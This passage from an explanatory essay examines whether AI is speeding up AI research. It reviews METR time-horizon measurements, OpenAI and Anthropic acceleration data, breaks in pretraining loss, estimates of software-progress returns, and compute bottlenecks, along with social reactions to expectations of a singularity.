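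The field is becoming less isolated in one respect, as more people want to join it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra calls safety a "super hot topic" among students. In 2026 the argument turned more toward the field's closeness to industry. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) criticises the movement for growing too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and calls on "humanists" to take the lead. The criticism about handing over the future revives the old dispute over transhumanism, this time among people who all fear superintelligence.

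### An upheaval caused by expectation

Fisher and Severini conclude by warning that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Jedlička considers a wider range of reactions. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. It occurs only when their reactions are powerful enough to redirect how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI, so protest or slow regulation alone does not qualify.

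The expectation can therefore defeat itself, since people may stop anyone from building a superintelligence if enough of them believe it is coming and dread it. Jedlička also allows that people may instead ignore the warnings or hurry to build one first. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose wages depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. His precedents are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He thinks talk of salvation and extinction makes such conflicts more likely, so Geraci's comparison matters in practice whether or not the predictions are true.

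Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack motivated by the same "doomer" writings that had inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Safety groups condemned the attack, while some members of the public celebrated it. The article suggests that such violence was perhaps foreseeable after a narrow technical community had raised the alarm without first building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action.

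Jedlička's idea is hard to test because he does not specify how large a reaction must be to count as a singularity, and he admits that its timing is difficult to predict. The founding of OpenAI might qualify, since its founders acted on an expectation and changed the course of the technology. A ban on superintelligence might also qualify if governments adopted and enforced it.

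## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

For decades nobody could test Good's idea, because no program could do any part of a researcher's job. That changed when language models became able to write and run code. AI companies' safety rules also created a need to measure the pace of research, because Anthropic can't otherwise tell whether it has doubled its usual pace.

For the feedback loop to work, AI must be able to do research tasks, its work must speed up research as a whole, and the faster research must produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to keep the process going. Researchers have fairly good measurements of what AI can do, disputed measurements of how much faster research has become, and almost no measurements of whether the speedup sustains itself.

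### Which research tasks AI can do

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this guess far too cautious, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them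 it had guessed how long people would take instead of timing them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the doubling time as four months, shorter than the average over six years. It also reports that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

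Even on coding tasks, test results can overstate what an AI can do. METR's *Notes*, a page of rough research updates, summarises a March 2026 finding about a well-known set of programming problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests.

AI agents can also be compared with people by how well each does on the same budget. In a note on "expenditure horizons", METR (2026) observed that agents do better than people when both have a small budget for a problem, but worse when both have a large one, because returns on spending diminish sooner for agents. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well. If agents one day do better at every budget, across all the work of building frontier AI, there will be no such budget and AI research will be automated by most definitions.

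OpenAI has tracked the outcomes of real requests from its own researchers. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

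Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents working unaided had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

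The doubling from 23% to 46% is good evidence that AI can do more of the work, though the set of tasks was not fixed. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they have been delegating harder and longer ones as the agents improve, which would make the gain look smaller than it is. They may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would make the gain look larger. In September OpenAI used an AI system to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out the cases it could not settle.

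Anthropic tried handing a whole research problem to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had the agents reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The result is impressive, but somebody had already picked the faults and found a way to score them, so the agents could work by trial and error.

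Choosing what research to try is a different skill from carrying it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do as well as that model about one time in 25. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. So the models that got much better at carrying out research in 2026 did not visibly get better at judging it, a weakness many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 had expected.

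### Whether research is going faster

A company could have AI do half of its research tasks and hardly speed up, if people spend the time they save on checking the results. METR found something similar in a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

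That trial used tools that are now very old. In February 2026 METR published newer results, in which returning participants took about 18% less time with AI and new ones about 4% less, though neither figure was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR had little confidence in these figures because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the cases where it helps most. The best method for measuring a speedup thus began to fail because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI.

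People's own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement, as the first trial showed. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR also thought the questions were poorly framed.

Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note, METR researcher Kwa inferred from this that coding agents probably make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. The inference depends on how well extra code can replace thinking and experiments. If coding is half of research and extra code can partly replace the other half, in the way economists commonly assume, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If code can't replace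 the other half at all, research can at most double, because that half still takes as long as before, and most of the extra code is wasted. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion.

OpenAI found that each of its researchers who run experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. It added that its computing power had also grown a lot, and that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as such counts.

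The most thorough attempt to measure progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They mainly used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result, that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

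Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Like chess ratings, the index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" on this scale might be a different multiple on another.

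In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, from which METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but most readers would take it to mean a figure well below two.

Faster progress may instead have come from a new training method, rather than from AI systems doing research. In 2024 companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by rewarding them for correct solutions. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April of that year, when agents were still too weak to do much research. An Epoch AI analysis found acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a set of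 programming puzzles that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models for those conditions.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, applies this to METR's result. When you separate the companies, the 2024 speedup is mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't conclude that the same training method simply reached Anthropic later. Each company would then have sped up once, and neither would be accelerating now. METR partly agrees, saying that causes other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 speedup, but it attributes most of the current speedup to AI.

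### A sudden drop in loss

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a much sharper break. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly in the hope that companies would agree on common limits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give ratios from four to ten.

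This measures results, so it bears on whether research is going faster but does not identify the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In this account, the model it finished around March 2026 used two years of ordinary human research at once, and the next ones used computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden acceleration if a company saves up discoveries and applies them together. The arithmetic makes this plausible, since loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the slow years and 0.12 in the nine months after February, or about 0.05 a year averaged over the whole period.

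Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. It also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. The code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces along the way.

In December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this curve also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Kaplan objects to the measure because large-scale reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models, greatly improved what models can do while hardly changing their loss. Conversely,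 neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows the early-2026 break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so test scores can rise while loss stays the same.

The breaks come in April 2024, October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the company and the measure. If AI were speeding up all of AI research, they should fall closer together.

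### Estimating r from past research

In the growth model described earlier, progress accelerates only if r, the number of software doublings for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. Researchers have tried to estimate r from past progress. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho of Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records of the effort that went into it, and at about 1.4 for computer vision, with a wide margin of error. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. After allowing for limits on how good software can get, they estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance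 that it would compress more than ten.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, or 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency doubled about 0.9 times a year overall, and would have doubled about 0.3 times a year from better model designs alone.

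Companies do not publish their total research effort, so the right-hand columns below simply suppose that it doubles once or twice a year.

| Measure of software progress | Doublings a year | r if effort doubles once a year | r if effort doubles twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Patel and Han, data and designs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Patel and Han, designs alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

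The low figures do not rule out an explosion, because Patel and Han used very little computing power and fairly easy tests, and some discoveries help only in large models. Deciding whether to include data is harder. AI can write and filter training data, so leaving data out probably understates r. But if much of the gain came from paying people to write good examples, automated researchers might not be able to repeat it.

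A reliable estimate of r above 1 would show that software could keep accelerating without more chips once AI does all the research. It would not show that r would stay above 1 for long, or that this acceleration has begun, since people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. An estimate below 1 would count against an explosion driven by software alone, but there could still be a large burst of progress that fades, or a feedback loop that includes building more chips. All these estimates measure the effect of adding human researchers. They may not hold for AI, because ten thousand copies of one AI may duplicate each other's ideas more than ten thousand people would.

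### Whether scarce chips would stop it

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as labour. If a company had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips than today, its speedup would depend on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists represent with a number, ρ. In the usual formula, research speed is (½C<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where C is computing power and L is labour, both equal to 1 today. If ρ is negative and C stays at 1, the speed can never exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>, even with infinite labour. This ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, about 5.7 when it is −0.4, and 32 when it is −0.2. There is no ceiling when ρ is zero or above.

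Forethought argues that ρ is probably close enough to zero for AI to speed up research considerably. Clever researchers can get more from each experiment, run smaller ones, or work on ideas that need little computing. Better algorithms also raise C without new chips. Critics at Epoch AI consider chips a more important constraint. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work, not for the final training of the models it released.

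Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. They got opposite results from two reasonable assumptions. Labour replaces computing power easily if research depends on the total amount of it, but hardly at all if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments predict how large models behave. People inside the companies may know, but they have little reason to publish the answer.

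An episode at OpenAI hints that chips are scarce. In August the company restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

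### Faster progress or self-sustaining progress

Acceleration can come from more chips, money and people, without any help from AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. Much of that money buys computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup at Anthropic. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation there, but the late arrival of a training method could still account for the speedup.

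Even a speedup caused entirely by AI may not compound. If AI makes research twice as fast and the resulting AI still makes it only twice as fast, progress continues at double the old pace without accelerating further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. The calculation is a fair reason for concern, but it assumes the third link of the loop, which one doubling of pace cannot establish.

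Several observations would help to distinguish a self-sustaining speedup from one that depends on outside inputs or a single new technique.

| Observation | If the speedup sustains itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pace over several years | Keeps rising, with each doubling of ability quicker than the last | Jumps once and settles, or follows spending |
| Progress with chips and staff held constant | Still accelerates | Stays steady or slows |
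| Teams that have to use last year's AI | Fall behind by more each year | Lose about the same amount each year |
| Timing at different companies | Follows the strength of the AI each one uses for research | Follows new chips or new training methods |

A long record of the pace of AI research is the easiest of these measures to collect but takes the longest, and an intelligence explosion might be well under way by the time the trend is clear. Comparing companies is quicker, but the company with the best AI also tends to attract the most money and staff, which could also explain faster progress. Making some teams work with old models would give the clearest answer, provided that the company measured what they discovered and not how much code they wrote. However, the company would lose part of its lead, and the programmers in METR's trial were already reluctant to give up AI for even a single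 task.

Revenue complicates even a clear result because it creates another feedback loop. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which are used to train better AI. This loop could sustain itself even with r well below 1. It would move only as fast as sales and construction, so it would be much closer to what Hanson expected of a whole economy than to one machine rewriting itself.
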